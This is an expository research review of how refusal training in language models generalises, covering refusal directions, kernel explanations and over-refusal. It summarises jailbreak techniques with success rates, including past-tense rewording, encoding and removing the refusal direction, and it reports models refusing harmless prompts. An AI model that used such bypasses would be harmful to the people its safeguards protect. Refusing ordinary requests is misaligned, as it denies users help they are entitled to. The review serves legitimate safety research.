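Stock refusals cannot be the whole cause, because over-refusal also develops without them. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) trained models on ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with harmful responses, using a loss that pushed the models away from those responses. The data contained no refusals. As the models became safer, they refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts, following the same curve as models trained on written refusals. This is consistent with the kernel account, in which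 making a compliant answer less likely also raises the refusal margin, and the change spreads to similar prompts. When the researchers added 3,335 harmless prompts containing words from the harmful ones, with helpful answers, Llama 7B did not become as safe as before. They also saw replies in other languages when they strengthened the penalty on harmful responses, and they suspect the machine-written training data is responsible. Under the kernel account, the smaller safety gain could instead arise because training on answers to the harmless prompts lowers the refusal margin on harmful prompts that share their words.

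## What refusal training changes inside the model

A few hundred examples can make a model refuse requests across many topics. Shared wording cannot fully explain this, because a request to counterfeit money and a request to poison someone have almost no words in common. The most likely explanation is that a pretrained model already represents harmfulness, and both requests activate that representation. Refusal training then only has to connect the representation to refusal.

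Researchers can test this by recording a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and looking for patterns that accompany harmful requests or refusals. This evidence is correlational, since a pattern can accompany refusals without causing them. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activations or the weights and checking whether the replies change.

### Harmfulness before safety training

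At each layer and token, the model's activations form a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. Researchers usually find a direction for harmfulness by averaging the activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. They also train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether a prompt is harmful.

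*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports results from probes on five Mamba base models, which process text without attention and have had pretraining but no safety training. The test used a version of XSTest whose harmful and harmless prompts were matched so closely in form that a classifier using only surface features did little better than chance. The probes ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 89% to 99% of the time. The information needed to tell "kill a person" from "kill a Python process" therefore seems to be present before refusal training, though a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

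Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked a related representation, three directions that separate moral from neutral text, through the training of OLMo-3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The directions were already close to their final form after 1,000 steps of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of 0.87, and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them to a cosine of 0.76, and later training stages barely changed them.

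### Why a few examples can be enough

The kernel account explains how refusals generalise to new topics through a shared representation. For any weight matrix, as for the last layer, the similarity of two prompts depends on the inner product of their input activations. If every refusal example pushes the matrix's output in the same direction, a training step also moves the output for a new prompt in that direction, in proportion to the sum of the inner products between the new prompt's activations and those of the training prompts.

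As a simplified example, suppose every harmful prompt has an activation of length 1, made up of a harmfulness component of 0.6 that all harmful prompts share and a topic component of 0.8 that is perpendicular to every other topic's. Two harmful prompts on different topics have an inner product of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so after one step on a single training prompt, a harmful prompt on a new topic moves 36% as far as the training prompt does. With ten training prompts on different topics, it moves 85% as far, and with a hundred, 98%. The percentage rises because the shared component's contributions add up across training prompts, while each topic component affects only its own prompt.

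The same calculation also covers the failures. With a hundred training prompts, a harmless prompt with a harmfulness component of 0.3 moves about half as far toward refusal as the training prompts do, which could be enough to cause over-refusal. A harmful request in an unfamiliar format, with a component of only 0.05, moves 8% as far, which could be too little for the model to refuse.

### A small change in the weights

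Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study how safety training changes a model's weights. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, they trained a small transformer on artificial inputs that combine a task with an object, because neither alone determines whether a request is safe. For example, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. During safety training, the model learned to output a single "null" token for unsafe combinations.

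They compared the weights before and after safety training and decomposed the difference, $\Delta W$, into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term responds to activations along $v_i$ and adds an output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. A few terms accounted for most of the effect, and they responded strongly to unsafe inputs but hardly at all to safe ones. Their outputs were also nearly perpendicular to anything the original matrix could produce, so safety training added a new signal instead of strengthening an old one. As training went on, the activations on unsafe inputs lined up until a single direction accounted for 62% of their variance, compared with 12% for safe inputs.

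These measurements are correlational, but Jain and colleagues also intervened on the weights directly. They set them to $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$, where $W$ is the matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change made by that training. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gradually restores the effect of safety training, and values above 1 exaggerate it. In a model trained by imitation, values above 1 increased resistance to adversarial prompts without harming performance on safe inputs.

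The artificial task makes a simple change more likely because every unsafe input has the same one-token answer. Real refusals are also repetitive, which partly explains why the gradients of harmful prompts lie in few directions. However, Jain and colleagues confirmed on Llama-2 and Llama-3 that safe and unsafe prompts form separate clusters and that the weight change is largely perpendicular to the original weights.

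### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a similarly simple structure in the activations of chat models. They computed candidate directions from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then chose one by testing how intervening on each changed the model's behaviour. Adding the chosen direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests. Removing it suppresses refusals of harmful requests, though in later experiments some refusals for reasons other than harm survived.

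In *Which Words a Model Fears*, adding a model's own refusal direction to harmless text raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on which of the eight models was tested. Random directions of the same length raised it by at most 0.02. Random directions still had less effect when scaled up to disturb the models' ordinary output as much as the refusal direction did, so the refusals were not a general reaction to disturbance.

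It is less clear whether the direction comes from pretraining. Arditi and colleagues found that activations in base models were about as similar to the corresponding chat models' refusal direction as activations in the chat models themselves. They concluded that safety fine-tuning repurposes an existing direction. Reblitz-Richardson computed the direction separately in the base and final versions of OLMo-3 and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the two. Matched random comparisons mostly stayed below 0.07, so the base model had a weak precursor. Noisy estimates don't explain the low value, since directions computed from different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

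Both results can be true. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations in a base model are 10 units apart, and the difference between them has a cosine of 0.155 with the later refusal direction. They are then still 1.55 units apart along that direction. This is enough to separate the two groups if activations vary little along it, and Reblitz-Richardson found unusually low variance along the refusal direction of the final model. On this reading, pretraining provides the information about harm, and refusal training builds most of the direction that turns that information into a refusal.

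### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

If refusal training connects a model's representations of harmfulness and refusal, the two should be separable. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the formatting markers that follow it.

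Researchers computed two cluster centres from the model's activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They did this at the end of the request and again after the formatting markers that follow it, then checked which centre the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. After the formatting markers, the mistakes grouped by whether the model had refused or answered. Over-refusal can therefore occur even when the model's activations correctly represent a request as harmless.

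Clustering shows only correlation, so Zhao and colleagues added an intervention. They appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests, and the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to an affirmative one such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it as "No".

The second result is weak evidence on its own, because "No" was already the usual reply. The first is more informative. Adding the same harmfulness direction without the appended question makes the models refuse, so the direction does not simply make them more agreeable. It appears to change how the models classify the request, and their reply then depends on the question.

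Reblitz-Richardson tested which information the refusal decision depends on by replacing part of the model's activations for one request with those from a matched request, using 42 such pairs. In OLMo-3, replacing more of the moral directions changed the model's moral judgements more, but affected refusal no more than replacing a single harm direction did. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend more on harm than on broader moral content, although about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside all the moral directions, including the harm direction. Llama's refusals, by contrast, depended on broad moral content, and the sample was too small to settle the question for Qwen.

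### Refusals on different grounds

Models also refuse requests because they lack information, abilities or context. If all refusals depended on a single direction, safety training would affect these refusals as well. Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the single-direction account in 2025. *Minionese* (2026) summarises their work as showing that refusal depends on multi-dimensional cones, each containing infinitely many directions that can control refusal.

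Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. They used 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones for each. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Most categories shared a pool of harmless prompts, which tends to make the directions look more alike, so the true differences may be larger.

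Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. They used 200 prompts, half of which the unmodified model handled wrongly. At the strengths they tabulate, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, in most cases to over 90%, while accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Adding a refusal direction therefore shifts the threshold for refusing without helping the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths.

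The directions did change the wording. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and those for harmful content produced warnings about safety or legality. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a core set of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and others specific to a topic or style.

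Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, separated the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, they found one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between them. They added a harmfulness direction to the model's activations on questions about itself that it already refused. The model still refused most of them, but its use of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. Each test used only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of the two effects are less certain than the contrast between them.

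*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge. The researchers built 213 sets of four similar prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask for an invented person's phone number, which the model cannot know, and another for a real person's, which it should not give. The other two are minimally edited versions that the model should answer. Matching the prompts this way reduces the chance that the comparison merely reflects a difference in topic.

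In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common axis, but this follows from the cosine similarity and is not additional evidence. The same calculation would give 0.71 for two perpendicular directions.

A probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, about as well as it identified safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Safety refusals may therefore depend more on the shared component. But accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off, and a badly placed one could cause some of the gap even if the direction itself transfers well.

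Knowledge refusals and safety refusals separated most clearly in the final layers, where the direction for knowledge refusals corresponded to words about availability and uncertainty, and the direction for safety refusals to words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. When they added either direction on prompts that the models normally answer, the version of Llama they tested refused much more often, but Gemma only slightly more. Safety training could therefore make a model more reluctant to answer factual questions, though they did not test this directly. Their prompts are also cleaner than those in real use, because they kept only the ones that all six models handled correctly.

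### Directions shared between models

If models learn similar representations from similar text, a refusal direction from one should work in another. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested this on models from five developers. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so Kim and Han ran 300 reference prompts through every model and described each direction by its cosine with the activations on each prompt, which gives 300 numbers per direction whatever the model's size.

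Kim and Han averaged the refusal directions of Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma in this form. They then converted the average into a direction for Mistral, using only Mistral's activations on the reference prompts. They derived the direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests and tested it on two out-of-distribution benchmarks. The table gives the refusal rates with the direction subtracted, with no intervention, and with the direction added.

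| Benchmark | Direction | Subtracted | No intervention | Added | Change from subtracted to added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Average of source models | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.65 | +0.43 |
| | Mistral's own | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.54 | +0.44 |
| | Random | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 | +0.07 |
| XSTest | Average of source models | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.00 | +0.46 |
| | Mistral's own | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.94 | +0.55 |
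| | Random | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 | +0.02 |

The transferred direction worked about as well as Mistral's own. But the reported gains of 0.43 and 0.46 are differences between the two extremes. Adding the direction to the unmodified model raised refusal by 0.32 on JailbreakBench and 0.14 on XSTest. Kim and Han also counted any reply that an automatic judge rated safe as a refusal, so a harmless, helpful answer would count as one. Twenty of the reference prompts came from XSTest, although none was identical to a test prompt.

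The refusal directions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.94 with each other, but only 0.23 to 0.30 with Gemma's. All five models had already had safety training, so the similarity could come from similar safety data as well as from pretraining. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that a single rotation mapped a transformer's refusal representation into the activation space of a model without attention, where it still controlled refusal.

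### Harmful prompts that do not inherit the refusal

This implies that refusal will not transfer through the harmfulness representation to an unseen prompt that does not activate it. The model may still refuse such a prompt because of a trigger word or its own earlier behaviour, but more training on familiar harmful requests will do little to help.

Jain and colleagues gave tasks new names that the safety data did not contain. The small transformer had learned in pretraining that the new and old names meant the same thing. Yet when the renamed requests got an unsafe answer, their activations were close to those of safe inputs, and the weight change from safety training had almost no effect on them. The analysis included only successful requests, so it does not show how often a new name has this effect.

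Activating the representation does not guarantee a refusal either. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model whose harmfulness directions for different languages were nearly the same in the middle layers, with cosines of 0.90 between English and Indian languages. Later layers produced the refusal using a different direction. A harmfulness signal added in an early-middle layer faded before reaching the output, so a model can detect harm equally well in two languages and still refuse more often in one. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that some adversarial prompts weaken the refusal signal while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

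A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to represent the request as harmful, or because it represents the harm but does not connect it to refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that developers need more or better safety data in the first case and need to repair the connection to refusal in the second. Refusal rates cannot distinguish the two cases. GPT-4o's harmful answers to past-tense requests, for example, could have either cause.

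Probes could in principle settle the question, but they can mislead on unfamiliar inputs. When the same researchers applied a probe to encoded prompts, it appeared to work on 14 encodings by a standard statistical test. After they compared it with prompts that were impossible to decode, only two of the 14 encodings remained, and they withdrew their claims about the mechanism.

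## Tests on new topics, rewordings and languages

A refusal rate can show how far a model's refusals extend beyond its training data, but not why the model answered a harmful request. To measure how far they extend, we need to know what the data contained. Researchers know what is in the refusal examples they add themselves, but they often add them to a chat model whose developer has not published its safety data. A topic or wording missing from the new examples may therefore have been in the developer's data.

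### From one harm category to the others

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to make six chat models refuse one category of request at a time (crime, hate, health advice, legal advice or sexual content), using 700 training prompts per category. For each category, they ran the model on harmful prompts twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. They then looked at the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and selected the 15% or 20% of output channels that contributed most to the difference between the two runs.

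Next they trained two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts. One copy, $\theta^+$, learned to begin with a refusal and the other, $\theta^-$, with a compliant answer. Only the selected channels could change. They edited the original weights by adding a multiple of the difference between the copies:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-).$$

This comes close to applying the tangent kernel directly. If each copy takes one small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, then $\theta^+ - \theta^-$ is $\eta$ times the sum of the refusal margin's gradients on the training prompts. The margin on any other prompt $x$ changes by about

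$$\Delta m(x) \approx \alpha\eta\sum_i k_0(x,x_i),$$

where $k_0$ is the part of the empirical tangent kernel that comes from the selected channels. The actual training used Adam and passed over the data eight times, so the formula is only a rough guide. It also has no harmless examples to hold the margin down on similar prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues instead chose $\alpha$ separately for each model and category, aiming to keep refusals of harmless prompts below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice.

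They tested each edited model on subsets of SORRY-Bench. These subsets roughly match the five categories, though some also include neighbouring topics. The table gives the rounded percentage of prompts each model refused, with matching categories in bold.

| Model | Test subset | No edit | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All 44 topics | 75 | 95 | 88 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
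| | Crime | 88 | **98** | 96 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| | Hate | 76 | 95 | **86** | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| | Health | 50 | 90 | 80 | **80** | 90 | 90 |
| | Legal | 65 | 100 | 95 | 100 | **100** | 100 |
| | Sexual | 68 | 98 | 93 | 95 | 98 | **98** |
| Gemma-3-4B | All 44 topics | 55 | 87 | 77 | 87 | 79 | 86 |
| | Crime | 64 | **93** | 85 | 94 | 86 | 92 |
| | Hate | 65 | 93 | **84** | 91 | 86 | 94 |
| | Health | 10 | 60 | 60 | **50** | 50 | 70 |
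| | Legal | 30 | 95 | 55 | 70 | **75** | 80 |
| | Sexual | 70 | 90 | 93 | 95 | 90 | **98** |

Training on the matching category gave no advantage. Averaged over the five subsets, Llama refused 92% of prompts after an edit for the same category and 95% after an edit for a different one. For Gemma, the averages were 80% and 81%. In the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the legal edit raised refusals on the legal subset from 5% to only 10%, while the health edit raised them to 55%.

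The other categories were probably not new to these models, since both refused most of SORRY-Bench before the edit. This matters because a prompt's starting margin, as well as the kernel, determines whether it crosses the boundary. If an edit raises every margin by 2, the model starts to refuse a prompt that began at −1 but still answers one that began at −5.

Refusal rates alone cannot rank prompts by their similarity to the training data. After training on 700 legal prompts, many of them mild (such as "Write three terms defining a court verdict"), Llama refused 43% of 500 held-out legal prompts from the same source, up from 4%. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench's crime prompts rose from 88% to 99%. The held-out prompts were more similar to the training data, but they presumably started much further from the boundary between compliance and refusal.

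Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the transfer to a part of the network that handles refusals in all categories. In Llama, the channels selected for two categories overlapped by about 73% on average, compared with 20% for random selections of the same size. But the researchers used the same lists of refusals and compliant openings for every category, which would produce some overlap even between unrelated topics. When they edited the least relevant channels of Gemma-3-4B instead, refusal rates in every category were within 11 percentage points of those from the original edit. The choice of channels may therefore matter less than the training itself.

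The study used one random seed, and the health subset has only about 10 prompts, so one reply changes its refusal rate by about 10 percentage points. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1% to between 1% and 11% in the two models. These harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so the low rates are weak evidence about harmless prompts that seem harmful, where the kernel account predicts the most over-refusal.

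### Refusals that did not transfer between kinds of question

Researchers can control everything a model has seen by training it from scratch on invented data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with small GPT-2-style models in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with six facts: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. They pretrained the models on the profiles of 10,000 people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about 5,000 of those people. The fine-tuning data also included questions about people the models had never seen, with "I don't know" as the response.

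They trained six versions in which these refusals covered from one to six of the kinds of fact, and tested each version on all six. The refusals hardly generalised. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" about a stranger's birth city did not say it about the stranger's employer. This held whether the refusals for different kinds of fact used the same strangers or different ones. Refusals always made up 12% of the data, so training on more kinds of fact left fewer examples of each and weakened refusal on the first kind.

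Unwanted effects were also limited to the kinds of question used in training. Teaching the model to refuse some kinds of question about unfamiliar people did not reduce its accuracy on other kinds of question about familiar people. In kernel terms, questions about different kinds of fact behaved as if they had almost no similarity.

The ordinary data may explain this. They held 30 answered questions for each of the 5,000 known people, so the model practised answering every kind of question. For the kinds without refusals, thousands of these examples lowered the refusal margin, which could have cancelled whatever spread from the kind trained with refusals. When a topic is missing from real safety data, developers don't usually add thousands of compliant answers to harmful requests on it. These models were also small and had seen only biographies, so they had little opportunity to form a general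 representation of not knowing something.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also varied how well a person's surname predicted their other facts. As the surname became more informative, models of all sizes from 100 million to 1 billion weights refused fewer questions about strangers. They explain this with a theorem for regularised kernel regression, which shows that, with enough data, the output for an input depends on the pattern in that region of the input space, not on whether that input was in the training set. A kernel that extends the surname pattern to new people will therefore produce confident guesses about strangers. A kernel with almost no similarity between different inputs would make strangers easy to detect but could not generalise.

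### Harmful requests in the past and future tense

Rewordings keep the topic and change only how the user asks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench into the past tense, up to 20 times each. They counted a request as successful if at least one of its rewordings got a harmful reply. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the success rates according to the GPT-4 judge.

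| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Repeating a request can raise these rates even without rewording. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sent plain harmful requests repeatedly and measured the share that succeeded at least once. Compared with a single attempt, repetition raised this share from 31% to 56% for GPT-3.5, but only from 4.6% to 7% for GPT-4o. Repetition therefore cannot explain most of the past-tense effect on GPT-4o, since past-tense requests already succeeded 57% of the time after one attempt.

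Twelve of the 100 requests failed on GPT-4o in all 20 past-tense attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, practically none would have failed every time. The failures were more common for harassment, disinformation and sexual content than for hacking or fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on the first three topics contain more conspicuous words, which remain when the tense changes. This fits a kernel in which shared words contribute to similarity.

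They offer two explanations for the weaker effect of the future tense. The safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more harmless. We cannot separate these explanations without the developers' data, which may also have included past-tense requests. Seemingly similar rewordings can have very different effects, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the figures were 53% for the past tense and 5% for the future tense.

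The past tense can also change what the user is asking for. A request to write a harmful article may become a question about how people wrote such articles, and a general answer to that question is less useful to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this with OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before replying. The models' answers were often less specific than the success rates suggest. Summaries of their reasoning sometimes described a request as potentially harmful but then treated it as historical. In those cases, the model seems to have detected the harm without refusing, although a summary may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI's separate input filter also blocked fewer past-tense requests (27%) than direct ones (78%).

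### Adding past-tense refusals to the training data

The fine-tuning data in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment was known to include past-tense examples. Refusals generalised to new past-tense requests, but the model also refused harmless requests more often.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same 394 refusals in every mix and changed only the number of ordinary conversations. There were about 19,300 ordinary conversations when refusals made up 2% of the data, and about 900 when they made up 30%. The increase in over-refusal between these two mixes therefore came with a drop in ordinary conversations. The kernel account predicts this, because ordinary conversations limit how far refusals spread.

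Learned refusals can also depend too much on wording. In a variant of their synthetic experiment, Wang, Dong and colleagues tied the question template for strangers to an unrelated attribute, such as profession, while questions about known people kept varied templates. As this link grew stronger, the model refused fewer questions about strangers and correctly answered fewer questions about known people.

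In the circuit-editing study, refusals did extend to disguised requests. Kasliwal and colleagues tested the edited models on 500 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests hidden in elaborate wording. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 32% to between 53% and 92%, depending on the category of the edit, and Gemma-3-4B's rose from 0% to between 33% and 89%. None of the added training prompts used such disguises. However, the edits could have made the models refuse more requests of every kind, and ruling this out would require testing them on harmless requests in equally elaborate wording.

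### Past-tense requests to newer models

Some models released after the 2024 study still had the past-tense weakness. OpenAI (2025) published its results from a joint exercise in which it and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to help promote racism when asked directly, but gave detailed historical information when asked which tactics had worked best in the past.

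OpenAI's main score covered the most harmful tenth of attempts, so we cannot compare it directly with the 2024 success rates. The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance* adds that errors by the automatic grader made the Claude models look weaker than they were, though the past-tense problem was still significant. Some of these answers may also not be failures, since a historian could ask the same question about racist propaganda. *PAST2HARM* (2026) adapts the past-tense attack to models that work with images as well as text.

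### When the instruction to abstain disappears

A new prompt can also leave out something that the training prompts included. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models to admit when they could not answer. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. On an answerable question, declining therefore had a higher expected reward than answering only if the model's chance of being right was below 10%.

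In one experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

This is surprising because prompts without the instruction were not new to the model. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model produces. With the instruction, the model sometimes declines, and training makes this more common. Without it, the model may decline so rarely that training never rewards it. Suppose training on prompts with the instruction also raised the refusal margin on those without it from −12 to −8. The model would still decline only about once in 3,000 attempts. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they recommend including the instruction in the system prompt,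 the text a developer places before every conversation.

They report more success with another kind of transfer. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the questions in FActScore, a test that calls for long factual answers, and MiMo-7B declined about 20%. They conclude that caution learned on short questions generalised to long ones. But training also included long answers, which were rewarded when every factual claim was supported. Their evaluation counted replies with no factual claims, such as refusals, as correct. If the reward did the same, training on long answers directly taught the models to decline.

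### Requests in other languages and formats

GPT-4o's results on SORRY-Bench suggest that translating a request can have much less effect than changing its tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also cite work by Li and colleagues in which RLHF and preference optimisation generalised across languages. One likely reason is that a multilingual model can represent a request and its translation with many of the same features, including a shared direction for refusal.

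Refusal rates can still differ between languages that share features inside the model, because later layers have to turn a signal of harm into a refusal. We also don't know how much translated safety data most developers use, so a high refusal rate in another language may reflect direct training rather than generalisation from English.

In languages with little training data, as with encoded requests, evaluations may count nonsense replies as refusals. To tell whether a model is refusing or failing to understand, researchers need to measure how well it answers harmless requests in the same language. If it answers 90% of them correctly and refuses few harmful ones, the problem is probably with its refusals. If it answers only 10% correctly, a low rate of harmful answers is not evidence that refusal training has generalised.

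Prompt format can matter a great deal even in a language with plentiful training data. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) tested models on Chinese prompts with multiple-choice constraints. On one dataset, the rate of harmful responses across seven versions of the test ranged from 10% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 8% to 57% for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer and so probably used Chinese safety data, so unfamiliarity with the language is unlikely to explain its high rates. Selecting a harmful option may give a user less help than a full set of instructions, so these rates may not be comparable with those for open questions.

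Results also depended on which model wrote the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate was 57% on the first dataset, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 96% on a second, written by Qwen3-Max. This 39-point gap occurred within a single language, and it is far larger than the change of at most four points that translation caused for GPT-4o in SORRY-Bench. Comparisons between languages therefore need translations of the same prompts, because differences between prompts could easily hide an effect of language or be mistaken for one.

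### Does capability generalise further than refusal?

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that many safety failures come from mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can learn to perform tasks in domains where it has not learned to refuse. Their best-known example is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. A large model may understand and answer a harmful request in Base64 because its safety training consisted of requests in plain language. On this view, making models larger does not solve the problem, because it can add capabilities in new domains without teaching the model to refuse in them.

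The kernel formula makes this idea precise. The pretrained model already has its capabilities, but the change in its refusal margin depends on how similar a prompt is to the safety data. Suppose training moves the margin on one harmful prompt from −2 to +2. A new prompt with the same starting margin and similarity $s$ to the training prompt ends at $-2+4s$, so the model refuses it only if $s$ is above 0.5. At a similarity of 0.4, the margin rises by only 40% as much, to −0.4, and the model still answers as competently as before.

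In this version, the gap need not grow with capability. A better model may process an encoded request through the same features as the plain request, which would raise $s$ and extend refusal to the encoded request. The gap could then be largest at an intermediate stage, where a model can decode the request but does not yet represent it in the same way as plain text. Models that cannot decode the request are harmless in that format because they cannot understand what is being asked.

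The experiment with invented people gives some controlled support to the hypothesis. The models learned to answer questions about 5,000 known people and could then answer them about another 5,000 whom they knew only from pretraining. Their refusals, by contrast, did not even extend from one kind of fact to another. The comparison is uneven because the models were trained to answer all six kinds of question but, in most versions, to refuse only some of them.

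Several results do not fit the simplest form of the hypothesis. The past tense is common, and o1's reasoning summaries suggest that a model can identify a request as harmful and still answer it because it seems historical. Over-refusal shows that refusals can also extend further than developers want. In the category experiment, a few hundred legal prompts were enough to raise refusals of requests about crime and sexual content.

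Evidence from recent models also suggests that developers can close particular gaps. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed methods of disguising a request succeeded in fewer than 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model, while a single persuasive message in ordinary language succeeded more often on both. The low rates could equally reflect training on disguised requests or better generalisation.

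The mismatched generalisation hypothesis is also hard to disprove when the safety data are secret, because any harmful answer can be taken as a sign that safety training did not generalise to that prompt. A stronger test would use a model with published training data and a prompt format that does not appear in its safety data. Researchers could then measure how much the change of format reduces the model's accuracy on harmless requests and its refusal rate on harmful ones. The hypothesis predicts a larger drop in refusal.

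## How the refusal examples and the training method change the result

Two developers can train on the same harmful prompts and still get models that refuse different unseen prompts. In Ren and Sutherland's formula for one training step, the error term determines which tokens become more or less likely. That term depends on the response paired with the prompt and on the loss.

### Fixed refusals and prompt-specific answers

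Models trained to refuse often open their refusals with the same words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts began "I cannot provide information". For harmless prompts, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmful prompts mixed with ordinary instructions, changing only the response to the harmful prompts. One version used a fixed refusal, another a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, and a third a safe answer written for each prompt. They compared replies with their targets using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share. Within roughly 100 steps, the models trained on either fixed sentence scored almost perfectly on training prompts and held-out harmful prompts.

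The unrelated sentence spread just as quickly as the fixed refusal, so the refusal's high score shows only that the model can recognise this kind of prompt and attach a fixed output to it. This is easy if the pretrained model already represents harmfulness. Identical targets also help because their effects add up.

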